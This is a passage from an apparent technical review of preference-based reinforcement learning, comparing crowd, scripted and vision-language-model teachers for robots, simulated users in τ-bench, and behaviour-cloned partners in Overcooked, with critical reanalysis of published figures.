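Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on the crowd's labels and on labels from an error-free scripted teacher. They combined the three offline algorithms with two reward models, a simple network and a transformer based on Kim's. The table gives averages over the nine MuJoCo locomotion datasets, with three runs per dataset.

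| Algorithm and reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Scripted rank | Crowd rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 | 1 | 5 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 | 2 | 1 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 3 | 3 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 5 | 4 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who tested only with scripted labels would choose TD3BC with the simple network, which ranks next to last with crowd labels. With TD3BC, the simple network leads the transformer by 11.5 points on scripted labels but trails it by 19.9 on crowd labels. Of the fifteen pairs of methods in the table, five reverse their order between the two kinds of labels.

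Three runs are very few, and the individual results vary a lot. For example, TD3BC with the simple network scored 74.5 with a spread of 59 using crowd labels on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset. But the method did worse with crowd labels on all nine datasets, and its score fell by 23 points on average. The spreads imply a standard error of about five points for that average, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the fall. The spreads don't include variation between crowds, however, and another hundred workers might produce a smaller fall.

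IQL with the simple network also scored very differently with the script and the crowd on some logs, although its average scores were close. On Hopper, switching from the script to the crowd raised its score from 70.1 to 87.1 on the medium-replay log and lowered it from 107.7 to 94.3 on the medium-expert log, and these changes nearly cancel in the average.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits human labels because it can pick out key events, as people do. This explanation fits the TD3BC results but not the IQL results, where the simple network did better than the transformer on these tasks with crowd labels. How well a reward model works with human labels evidently depends on the algorithm that uses its rewards, so results for one combination may be a poor guide to another.

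Some of the published figures look like copying errors. IQL and TD3BC have identical scores, including the spreads, when trained directly on the Walker2d benchmark rewards. One Hopper score for IQL with the transformer and scripted labels is also listed as a TD3BC score for training on the benchmark reward. Neither apparent error affects the TD3BC results with learned rewards, so the main reversal still holds.

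Scripted and crowd labels sometimes worked far better than the benchmark reward. On nine datasets with a simulated robot hand, CQL averaged 2.1 when it trained directly on the benchmark reward, but with the simple network it averaged 42.4 using scripted labels and 40.2 using crowd labels. The score of a policy trained on the benchmark reward is therefore a poor upper limit for what labels can achieve, at least with this algorithm and its settings.

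Yuan and colleagues also used the crowd to compare ways of choosing questions, collecting new sets of 100 human labels with different selection rules. B-Pref's experiments had favoured pairs on which several reward models disagree, but they used a scripted teacher that can't get confused. With human labels on Hopper's medium-replay log, selection by disagreement scored 63.3 and random selection 42.8. Yuan and colleagues report a similar advantage in a maze, but the maze figure for random selection also appears in their main results for a different algorithm, so that comparison is doubtful. The Hopper result suggests that questions chosen by disagreement can help even when people find them harder.

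### Games and driving

The crowd's labels looked even better on five Atari games. With 2,000 labels per game and a version of CQL, they led to higher scores than scripted labels in all five. The scores in Breakout were 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, and in Q*bert they were about 11,300 and 8,170. Only Breakout and perhaps Q*bert are real evidence of an advantage, because the other three differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

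Yuan and colleagues think that people noticed details of play that the score doesn't capture. That is plausible because a player can be well placed to score without scoring within a two-second clip, and a script that reads only the points would miss this. Yet workers were instructed to prefer the clip that scored more in Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert. If their labels were better than the script's, they must have been judging something besides points. The Q*bert result also contrasts with that of Christiano and colleagues, whose agent never got past the first level with human answers. The practice session may have helped, but learning from a log of fairly good play is also an easier problem.

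Driving performance is measured by how often the car completes the task. This is a somewhat fairer measure than the benchmark reward, which here combines eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for a collision and a penalty of 0.3 for each time step. All the policies were trained with IQL.

| Driving task | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
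| Cruising on a straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Turning left at a junction | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The crowd's advantage over the script comes mostly from the left turn. On that task, the workers put finishing and avoiding a crash ahead of speed, while the benchmark reward adds all its terms together. The paper describes the crowd's policies as more conservative and shows one scene in which the crowd's policy waits behind a stopped car and the policy trained on the benchmark reward hits it. But the average speeds don't support this description in general, since the crowd's policy was slower when cruising and slightly faster on the other two tasks.

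### When almost any reward will do

If two kinds of label lead to equal scores, the labels may be equally good, or the task may not depend much on the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) examined this problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that offline algorithms sometimes learned good behaviour even when every reward was zero or the sign of the true reward was reversed.

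This is possible because offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions. IQL trains its policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones it estimates to be better than average. If all rewards are zero, no action seems better than any other, so IQL imitates them all equally. When half the recorded actions come from an expert, imitation alone can produce a good policy.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a way to check how much this matters when comparing teachers. Its method, VOTP, starts with ten labelled pairs, compares videos to find unlabelled clips that resemble the labelled ones, and uses the matches to label thousands more pairs automatically. The human labels for locomotion came from Kim's 2023 datasets. The paper also includes IQL trained on the benchmark reward and on a reward of zero.

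| Dataset | Zero reward | Benchmark reward | VOTP, scripted labels | VOTP, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.5 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 109.9 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 83.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
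| Sweeping into a hole | 46.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Policies averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels, a difference of only 3.1 points. But a policy that learns nothing from its labels should already score about 54, so scripted labels added 24.4 points and human labels added 21.3, or about 87% as much. That is still a good result, though the gap is proportionally larger than it looks from the raw scores.

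On Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, human labels scored 90.8, while zero reward, which gives the learner no information, scored 100.7. A slightly wrong reward model can lead the policy away from good recorded behaviour that plain imitation would have kept. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, IQL with the simple network scored 109.8 with scripted labels and 109.4 with crowd labels. Because zero reward does so well on this dataset, the similar scores are almost no evidence that the two sets of labels are equally informative.

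The problem doesn't affect every dataset. Training with zero reward scored only 19.4 on Walker2d medium-replay, so a policy that does well there must have learned something from its labels. Negating the reward also lowered scores on every dataset the VOTP paper tested, including Walker2d medium-expert, where the score fell to 20.9. Insensitivity to reward can't explain the reversal with TD3BC either, because its scores would have stayed the same if the labels had made no difference. A large gap between teachers on these benchmarks is therefore more informative than a small one, and a zero-reward baseline shows how informative a small one is.

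The paper's comparison of teachers lists the same scripted results for plate-sliding and sweeping, a mean of 57.6 and a spread of 5.4. Its main results give sweeping the same mean but a spread of 7.4. Probably only the spread was miscopied, which would not affect the averages.

VOTP's scripted test used only human labels for Hopper's medium-replay log, because scripted labels remained ineffective for all the methods tested, even in large numbers. Kim and colleagues, however, had scored 94.2 on the same log with 500 scripted labels, so scripted labels that fail with one set of methods can work well with another.

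### When most labels look wrong

Researchers often treat a label as noise if it contradicts the benchmark reward. This makes sense for slips and careless answers, but it is hard to defend for the two pen-turning datasets in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, where 60% and 55% of the labels contradict the reward.

A high contradiction rate is more surprising in a dataset with more pairs. The pen datasets that An and colleagues used have 100 pairs each, so random answers would contradict the benchmark reward on at least 55% of pairs about one time in five, and on at least 60% about one time in 35. The pen datasets of Yuan and colleagues have 2,000 pairs each, and at that size random answers would almost never reach even 55%. So either the labels contain almost no information about the benchmark reward, or they systematically reflect some other criterion.

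The instructions for Yuan's workers suggest how human and scripted labels could often disagree without either being mistaken. The hand has to turn a pen to match a target, and workers are told to prefer a clip in which the pen ends up aligned over one in which the hand is still adjusting it. Suppose clip A starts badly but ends with the pen aligned, while in clip B the pen stays close to the target but never gets there. Workers following the instructions would choose A, but a script that adds up rewards for closeness at every step could score B higher.

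Policies trained on human labels for this task can still earn a high benchmark score. An and colleagues' policies scored 76.3 and 75.1 on their two pen datasets, while IQL trained on the benchmark reward scored 53.8 and 51.3. If their labels also contradict the reward often, the high scores must come partly from the policies staying close to successful recordings. Training DPPO on the same pairs with shuffled labels would be an easy way to test this, and a score near 75 would mean that the labels hardly mattered.

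### The benchmark reward as judge

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a deeper weakness in all these comparisons. They collected human labels because hand-written rewards represent people's wishes poorly, but then used hand-written rewards to score most of the policies. Kim and colleagues defend this practice for their own data, arguing that their labellers were experts who knew the tasks well. The practice is reasonable when everyone has the same goal, but it makes the benchmark least suitable for people whose preferences differ from that goal.

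The benchmark used to score policies can also be flawed. An and colleagues left out D4RL's maze tasks because of a bug. The logged data are based on a goal that moves at the start of each episode, but the test environment always puts it in the same place. The best policy under the logged data would sweep past all the possible goals, while the best policy in the test goes straight to the fixed goal. When An and colleagues corrected the bug, IQL's score on one medium-sized maze fell from 62.0 to 1.5. Maze results in both *Preference Transformer* and *Uni-RLHF* may therefore depend on which policies happened to suit the bug, whoever supplied the labels.

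People can judge the finished policies instead. Kim and colleagues watched pairs of maze runs without knowing which reward model had produced each, and preferred those from Preference Transformer. They were judging their own method, though, and skipped pairs in which both robots failed equally. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three walking videos. The policy in the videos had learned from crowd labels for qualities such as speed, stride and human-likeness. All five people correctly identified the most human-like walk, and four identified the least human-like. No benchmark reward measures how human-like a walk is, so a scripted teacher couldn't have taught or scored it.

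People can often see whether a real robot arm has succeeded at a task without using a reward function. With five human labels, VOTP lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five for a policy that used the labels without spreading them to other clips. With ten labels, VOTP opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts, compared with five for the other policy. Ten attempts are too few to establish either difference, but the success rate doesn't depend on the rules that generated the labels.

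Crowd workers can also help a robot without defining its reward. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), Torne, Balsells and colleagues describe HuGE, in which people choose which of two situations is closer to the goal. Non-experts gave 2,678 of these labels. The robot uses them only to decide where to explore next, and learns how to act from its own experience. A wrong label may send the robot to explore in the wrong place, but it doesn't become part of the objective used to train the policy, so HuGE is less sensitive to unreliable labels than a method that fits a reward to them.

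*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collects human comparisons of policies after training. Evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies on a real robot, and say which did better without knowing which is which. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven general-purpose policies. These policies did not learn from crowd labels, so the ranking can't show whether scripted tests pick the right reward-learning method. The same procedure could show this if researchers used it to compare policies trained on scripted labels with policies trained on human labels. For the two versions of TD3BC, it would show whether people also prefer the policies that score higher on the benchmark reward.

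## Vision-language models as stand-in teachers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A VLM teacher is one that judges robot behaviour in place of a person. It needs only pictures of the robot and a sentence describing the goal, whereas a scripted teacher needs an existing benchmark reward and crowd workers have to watch thousands of clips.

A developer may want to use a vision-language model's (VLM's) answers as training labels. These labels only have to produce a robot that does the task, whether or not a person would have given the same ones. A researcher may instead want to use a VLM to estimate how a new method would perform with people, without recruiting any. This use is much more demanding, because the VLM's mistakes must affect the method roughly as human mistakes would. Oracles' labels often train good robots even though their answers are unlike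 a person's, so a VLM that works for the first use may not work for the second.

### Two images and a goal

The starting point for much of this work is RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024 that puts a VLM in the place of the person in Christiano and colleagues' loop. As Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) explain in *VARP*, a later method that reuses its prompts, each label takes two queries:

1. The software picks two images from the robot's recorded experience.
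2. The VLM receives both images and the goal in words, such as "open the drawer". It writes a free-form comparison of how well each image meets the goal.
3. A second prompt contains that comparison and asks for a label, which is either the preferred image or "no preference".
4. The software discards the pairs with no preference and fits a reward model to the rest, using the Bradley–Terry model.
5. The policy trains on the learned reward, and its new behaviour supplies new images.

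According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), RL-VLM-F outperformed two simpler approaches on every task tested. One asked the VLM for a numerical score, and the other based the reward on how similar the image was to the text of the goal.

Christiano's contractors watched a second or two of movement, while this VLM receives one still image from each attempt. Step 4 also discards ties, which may have given Metcalf's crowd its early lead.

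### Label quality against a simulator

A final image doesn't show how the robot reached that state. Two robot arms may leave a drawer equally far open, one after a direct pull and the other after a long detour. Singh and colleagues therefore draw the path of the robot's hand on the final image, in a colour that darkens with time. They tested this with GPT-4o on simulated robot-arm tasks, using the benchmark reward as the reference. When two attempts ended in nearly the same state, the model's preferences matched the reward on 68% of pairs without the paths and 84% with them.

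Reported success rates also rose from below 50% to around 80%. But VARP changes both the VLM's input and how the reward model is trained, so the drawn paths may not account for all of the improvement.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested whether a VLM's answer depends on the order of the images. For each of seven simulated tasks, they took 100 images and queried every pair in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task. As a reference, they used distances in the simulator to rank the images. The better image was the one with the object closer to its goal or, if the object was in the same place in both, the one with the gripper closer to the object.

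| Task | VLM | Chose the second image | Matched the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 (16B) | 81% | 59.4% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 (16B) | 94% | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 (16B) | 93% | 47.7% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 (16B) | 89% | 48.5% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL (8B) | 40% | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL (8B) | 41% | 70.2% |
| Turn on a light | Qwen3-VL (8B) | 56% | 60.4% |

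Each pair of images appears in both orders, so a teacher that judges the images should choose the second one about half the time. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the second image so often that its two labels must have conflicted on at least 87% of the pairs. Qwen3-VL was far less biased. But each model labelled only one set of tasks, and the kitchen tasks came with a longer prompt, so the models may not account for all of the difference. Both are small models chosen for their low cost.

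Swapping the order of the images will reveal a model's bias toward one position, but repeating the same question won't. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, query a model several times in shuffled order and take the majority answer. Their confidence score is the average of the confidence the model reported when it gave that answer and the share of answers that agree. If three of five answers agree and the model reported 0.9 each time, the score is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. A model that always picks the second image will split its votes about evenly, which lowers the score. Shuffling doesn't improve the model's ability to interpret the images.

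Some of the labels counted as wrong are also defensible. Müller and Kudenko describe one robot that moved an object closer to its goal and then let go of the handle, and another that has a firm grip but has made less progress. Their reference ranks the first higher, but a person could reasonably prefer the second.

They then trained robots on labels like these. Adding the learned reward to a simple reward for having the object at its goal helped with the window task but hindered the button and burner tasks, even though the labels for those two were more accurate. Accuracy on a fixed set of images therefore didn't reliably predict which tasks the labels would help with.

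Their own method limits the harm from wrong labels. It treats the VLM-trained score as a potential, so the robot is rewarded only for the change in score from one moment to the next. Ignoring a small discount, a robot that moves from a state rated 0.2 to one rated 0.6 gains 0.4, and loses it again if it goes back. It gains nothing by staying in a state that the VLM overrates, so bad labels slow down learning without changing which behaviour is best. When they replaced the VLM with a script that got every label wrong, the robot still learned to open the door. But the method works only if something else detects success, and in these experiments the benchmark did that.

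### Label quality against people

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement as the reference in a racing game. A language model writes several reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each. A VLM, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs. A person then comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write better reward functions.

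To check the VLM, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents without knowing what the VLM had chosen. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people judged each pair. The goal was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The VLM saw video, telemetry (recorded numbers describing the car's state and controls), or both.

| Source of the preference | Agreement with people |
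|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| VLM with video and telemetry | 74.1% |
| VLM with telemetry only | 71.5% |
| VLM with video only | 63.0% |

The people judged from video alone. When the VLM also had only the video, it agreed with them just 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It came close to human agreement when it used numbers that the people never saw. That is fine for a developer who wants labels, but it makes the VLM's judgments doubtful evidence of what people notice in a clip.

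Ma and colleagues treat agreement among people as an upper limit for the VLM, but a good judge could exceed it. If each person is right 88% of the time and errs independently, two people will agree on about 79% of pairs, while a judge who is always right will agree with each of them on 88%. Under the same assumptions, the VLM was right about 82% of the time with both kinds of input and 67% with video alone, so it was further behind the people than it appears in the table.

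The VLM successfully replaced people in choosing which agent to keep, but replacing the human comments as well was much less successful. All ten final agents stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track when the comments came from one of the paper's authors, compared with only three of ten when they came from a language model.

GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. *R³* (August 2026), a paper about training robots to reason in words, compared newer VLMs with the majority vote of three people on 100 written responses. Qwen3.5 matched the majority on 90, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 93. The three people matched it on 94.7 on average, but their own votes helped determine the majority, which raises that figure. However, scoring a written response doesn't require judging whether a gripper has closed around a handle.

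### Failures scored as successes

The largest test of VLMs as judges of real robots is RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 episodes with 14 types of robot. In *RoboReward* (January 2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues gave 22 models a task description and a video and asked for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They report the average distance from the correct score, so lower is better.

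The reference is partly human and partly machine-made. A thousand episodes come from RoboArena, where human evaluators had scored each attempt. Most of the others come from collections of successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had to create failures. They either cut the video short or kept it and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini planned and checked these examples. One person then reviewed each test example, with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen, and the team removed any the reviewer rejected.

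They also trained two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, on similar data. The table shows average error and rank among the 22 models, first on the whole benchmark and then on the RoboArena episodes alone.

| Model | Error, all episodes | Rank | Error, RoboArena | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 2 | 0.862 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 3 | 1.028 | 11 |
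| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 4 | 0.806 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 5 | 1.234 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 7 | 0.847 | 3 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 11 | 1.002 | 10 |

The models rank quite differently on RoboArena, where people scored real attempts, than they do overall. GPT-5 mini falls to fifth on RoboArena, and it may do well overall partly because it helped to make the labels. Gemini 3 Pro falls from fifth overall to eighteenth on RoboArena. RoboArena holds about a third of the episodes, but the overall figure counts it as only one of 23 equally weighted groups. The RoboArena column is more relevant to anyone who wants to know how people would judge a robot.

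Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

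The results from the person's rewards and RoboReward 8B's differ by five trials on one task and two on the other, which could be chance. Gemini's results are too far behind for chance to explain. The comparison also changes the kind of feedback, because the person rewarded only complete success while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Still, it is a rare case of a robot trained separately on human and VLM judgements. A test with Gemini's rewards would have badly underestimated how well this learning method works with a person.

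The paper shows some of Gemini's mistakes. In one video, the arm misses the handle and the drawer stays shut, but Gemini scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opens, but Gemini gave it a 2. In a third, the robot is still holding the monkey above the towel, and Gemini again gave a 5. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues asked for a description of the first video, Gemini named the objects correctly but described the usual sequence, in which the gripper closes around the handle and pulls.

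Newer models have improved little on this benchmark. The April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 has an error of 0.66, or 0.63 with its highest reasoning setting. *D&A* (November 2026) separates describing a video from scoring it, and also reaches 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. The paper finds that VLMs prompted in the ordinary way are still biased towards reporting success when the robot hasn't finished the task.

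That bias is a real weakness, but an error of 0.63 may also include mistakes in the labels. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues don't report how much two people's scores would differ on the same episodes, so it's unclear how close the best models are to human performance. Training data can also distort such tests. The new method didn't improve Gemini 4 Argon's results on another benchmark, though it did elsewhere, so *D&A* suggests that Google may have trained the model on that benchmark's episodes.

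### Whether the mistakes are human ones

A person and a VLM can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. If each matches the benchmark reward on 75% of pairs, they may agree with each other on anywhere from 50% to 100% of pairs.

Some VLM errors resemble human errors. The small model that Li and colleagues tested mostly confused images that looked alike, and people are also less accurate on close pairs. In *R³*, Qwen3.5 disagreed with the human majority only on responses that the annotators also found ambiguous, apart from occasionally confusing a red pentagon and a red moon. A VLM that mistakes a hovering toy for one resting on a towel makes a similar error to the people who approved of OpenAI's robot when it only appeared to be grasping an object.

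Other VLM errors are unlike those people make. It is hard to imagine an attentive person describing a successful pull on a drawer that never moved. People may favour the first or last clip they see, but a worker who chose the second one 94% of the time would probably fail the accuracy checks that Yuan and colleagues used on their crowd. Because a single VLM gives all the labels, a systematic error can also affect every label, whereas a majority vote among 50 workers removes mistakes that only a few of them share.

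None of these studies compares several learning methods on both VLM and human labels, so they can't show whether a VLM teacher would rank methods as people do. Yuan and colleagues' datasets would be good for testing this. A VLM could label the same pairs as their crowd, and researchers could then retrain the same six combinations of algorithm and reward model. If TD3BC with a simple network dropped from first place to about fifth, as it did with the crowd's labels, that would be evidence that the VLM can stand in for people when choosing a method.

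### Simulated customers

Researchers have studied the second use more thoroughly in customer service. In the τ-bench test, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

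The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers volunteered their details at the start, stayed polite and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or play characters than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, not to greater realism.

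Better models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. A prompt based on the study's findings moved some features of the simulated behaviour closer to people's, but in a trial on 50 tasks the overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

These gaps may differ in size, and even in direction, in robot teaching. A simulated customer steers the conversation, so an obliging one makes the agent's job easier. A teacher who only chooses between two clips can't help in this way, and the main risk is that wrong answers will spoil the reward. That is why simulation raised the agent's success rate on τ-bench, while Gemini's rewards lowered the robot's. The biases in judgement also differ. GPT-5.1 judged the conversations too generously on how natural the agent seemed but slightly too strictly on whether the agent had completed the task,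 while VLMs that judge robots tend to be too generous about completion.

Excessive cooperation would matter more where the teacher takes an active part, such as by demonstrating a task, correcting the robot or deciding when to speak up. A simulated teacher that always gives prompt, clear corrections would make a robot look easier to teach than it is.

The weakness of automatic scoring does carry over to robots. τ-bench marks a conversation as a success if the final database is exactly right. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A robot benchmark's reward can also mark successes as failures and failures as successes, so a VLM that agrees with the reward may still be wrong about whether the robot succeeded, and one that disagrees may be right.

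Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. Researchers who use VLM teachers could compare their learning methods in the same way.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer who wants only training labels can combine a VLM with people. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefVLM, a method that uses a VLM for most labels and people for the doubtful ones. Its VLM is LIV, an older kind of model that scores how well an image matches a text instead of writing answers. The software adds up these scores over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

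It then compares each label with the current reward model's prediction, measuring their disagreement with the logarithmic loss normally used to fit reward models.

- If the conflict is low, the software accepts the label.
- If it is above 6.9, the reward model considers the label less than 0.1% likely, and the software reverses it.
- If it is in between, the pair is uncertain, and a sample of these pairs goes to a person.

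If the VLM prefers segment A and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.9, the conflict is 0.1 and the VLM's label is normally kept. If the reward model gives A a probability of 0.01, the conflict is 4.6 and the pair may go to a person, depending on the lower threshold, which changes during training. The person's answers also help adjust the VLM to the task.

On five simulated robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000. When the VLM had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, 500 were enough. Choosing which pairs to send to the person helped, since random pairs gave worse results. Labels from LIV alone failed to train a useful policy, even with the filter. The filter relies on a reward model trained on the same labels, so without any human labels it can reinforce the VLM's mistakes instead of catching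 them. Stronger VLMs might need fewer human labels than LIV did.

The paper doesn't report who gave the human labels or how often they were wrong. This matters because the pairs that confuse a VLM and a reward model may be hard for people too, like the pairs chosen by disagreement in *CLARIFY*. PrefVLM would then be using people's least reliable answers to correct the VLM. A trial in which recruited workers also labeled a few obvious pairs for comparison would show how much of the reduction in human labels remains.

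## Behaviour-cloned partners in Overcooked and after

The simulated teachers described so far only judge what a robot has done. A robot that shares a kitchen or takes tools from someone's hand also needs to practise with a partner that moves. Researchers often use a human proxy, a model trained on recorded human behaviour that chooses an action at every step in a person's place. Most build it by behaviour cloning, which trains it to copy the recorded actions.

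A simulated partner's errors can compound, whereas a simulated teacher that mislabels one pair of clips gives the learner only one bad label. If the partner steps the wrong way, it changes the situation in which both players make their next moves. After a few such errors, the game may look so different from the recordings that the clone has no relevant examples to copy.

The tasks in this section have a known reward, such as points for delivering soup, so the person is a partner rather than a teacher. Testing with a simulated partner can still produce scores, rankings or failures that differ from those seen with real people.

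### Cooking with a clone

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The game has five layouts. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, in Forced Coordination neither can finish a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the best plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

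The researchers suspected that self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, would produce poor partners for people. Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points, but the team gets only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

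To test this, they recorded pairs of crowd workers playing together. After they removed incomplete and very poor games, 12 to 17 games remained per layout. They split these at random into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloned model on each. A new agent then trained with one clone and was tested with the other, the held-out human proxy.

The split makes the test less circular than one with a matched teacher, because the agent can't learn the exact habits of its test partner. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the held-out proxy, as a "gold standard". That agent scored higher than the one trained with the other clone, so part of the score in a matched test comes from training with the test partner.

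The two clones still have a lot in common. Both learned from the same pool of workers, who played with other people and never with an AI. Both use the same small network and the same 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion. If people respond to something outside those features, neither clone can reproduce it. The researchers also trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand, preferring a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner. They acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

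The clones also tended to get stuck repeating one action indefinitely, for example by walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random once it had stayed in the same position for three steps. They saw no other effect on its behaviour. A separate experiment with planning agents needed partners that didn't act at random, and the agent and the proxy often got caught in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones also scored well below the average person.

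### With the proxy and with people

When paired with the proxy, self-play agents did far worse than with copies of themselves and struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent on all five layouts. The clone-trained agent again did best overall, leading on three layouts and roughly matching the best alternative on the other two.

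Testing with the proxy therefore identified the best agent but exaggerated its lead. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the lead was smaller with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if a person was standing in the way. People could learn to keep clear, but the proxy never learns during a game. Adapting helps most with an inflexible partner, so it would raise the self-play agents' scores more than the clone-trained agent's.

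The human result is weaker when all the games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of the 300 planned games because participants weren't cooperating, many of them apparently trying to find out what would break the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but real users may also test a new robot by getting in its way, and a clone of cooperative players is unlikely to do so. The researchers also improved the agents' training settings after the human study and updated only the simulated results, so the simulated and human tests used slightly different agents.

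The clone-trained agent might have succeeded for a reason other than the clone's resemblance to people. Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Choosing agents with artificial partners

Later work made that explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to work with people without using recordings of them. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they develop different habits. It keeps three versions of each (untrained, half-trained and fully trained) and trains a new agent to work with all 96.

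Human tests are expensive, so the researchers used artificial partners to choose which agents to test with people. The agents had not trained with any of these partners, which were a human proxy, 60 self-play agents of varied skill, and untrained agents. The proxy was trained on half of the recorded games, of which there were only five per layout.

FCP did best with all three groups. It beat the clone-trained agent even when the partner was the human proxy. That test should have favoured the clone-trained agent, because its training partner was cloned from the other half of the same recordings.

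Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. In the comparisons reported for both tests, the ranking was the same, with FCP first and the clone-trained agent ahead of self-play. Including untrained and half-trained partners in FCP's training also proved important in both tests. When the researchers removed these partners, deliveries with the proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and teams with people also delivered significantly fewer soups.

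This procedure could still miss a good agent, because a version that would work well with people may never be tested with them if it does badly with artificial partners. Strouse and colleagues reduced this risk by including several low-scoring agents in the human test, but they left out two other versions of FCP.

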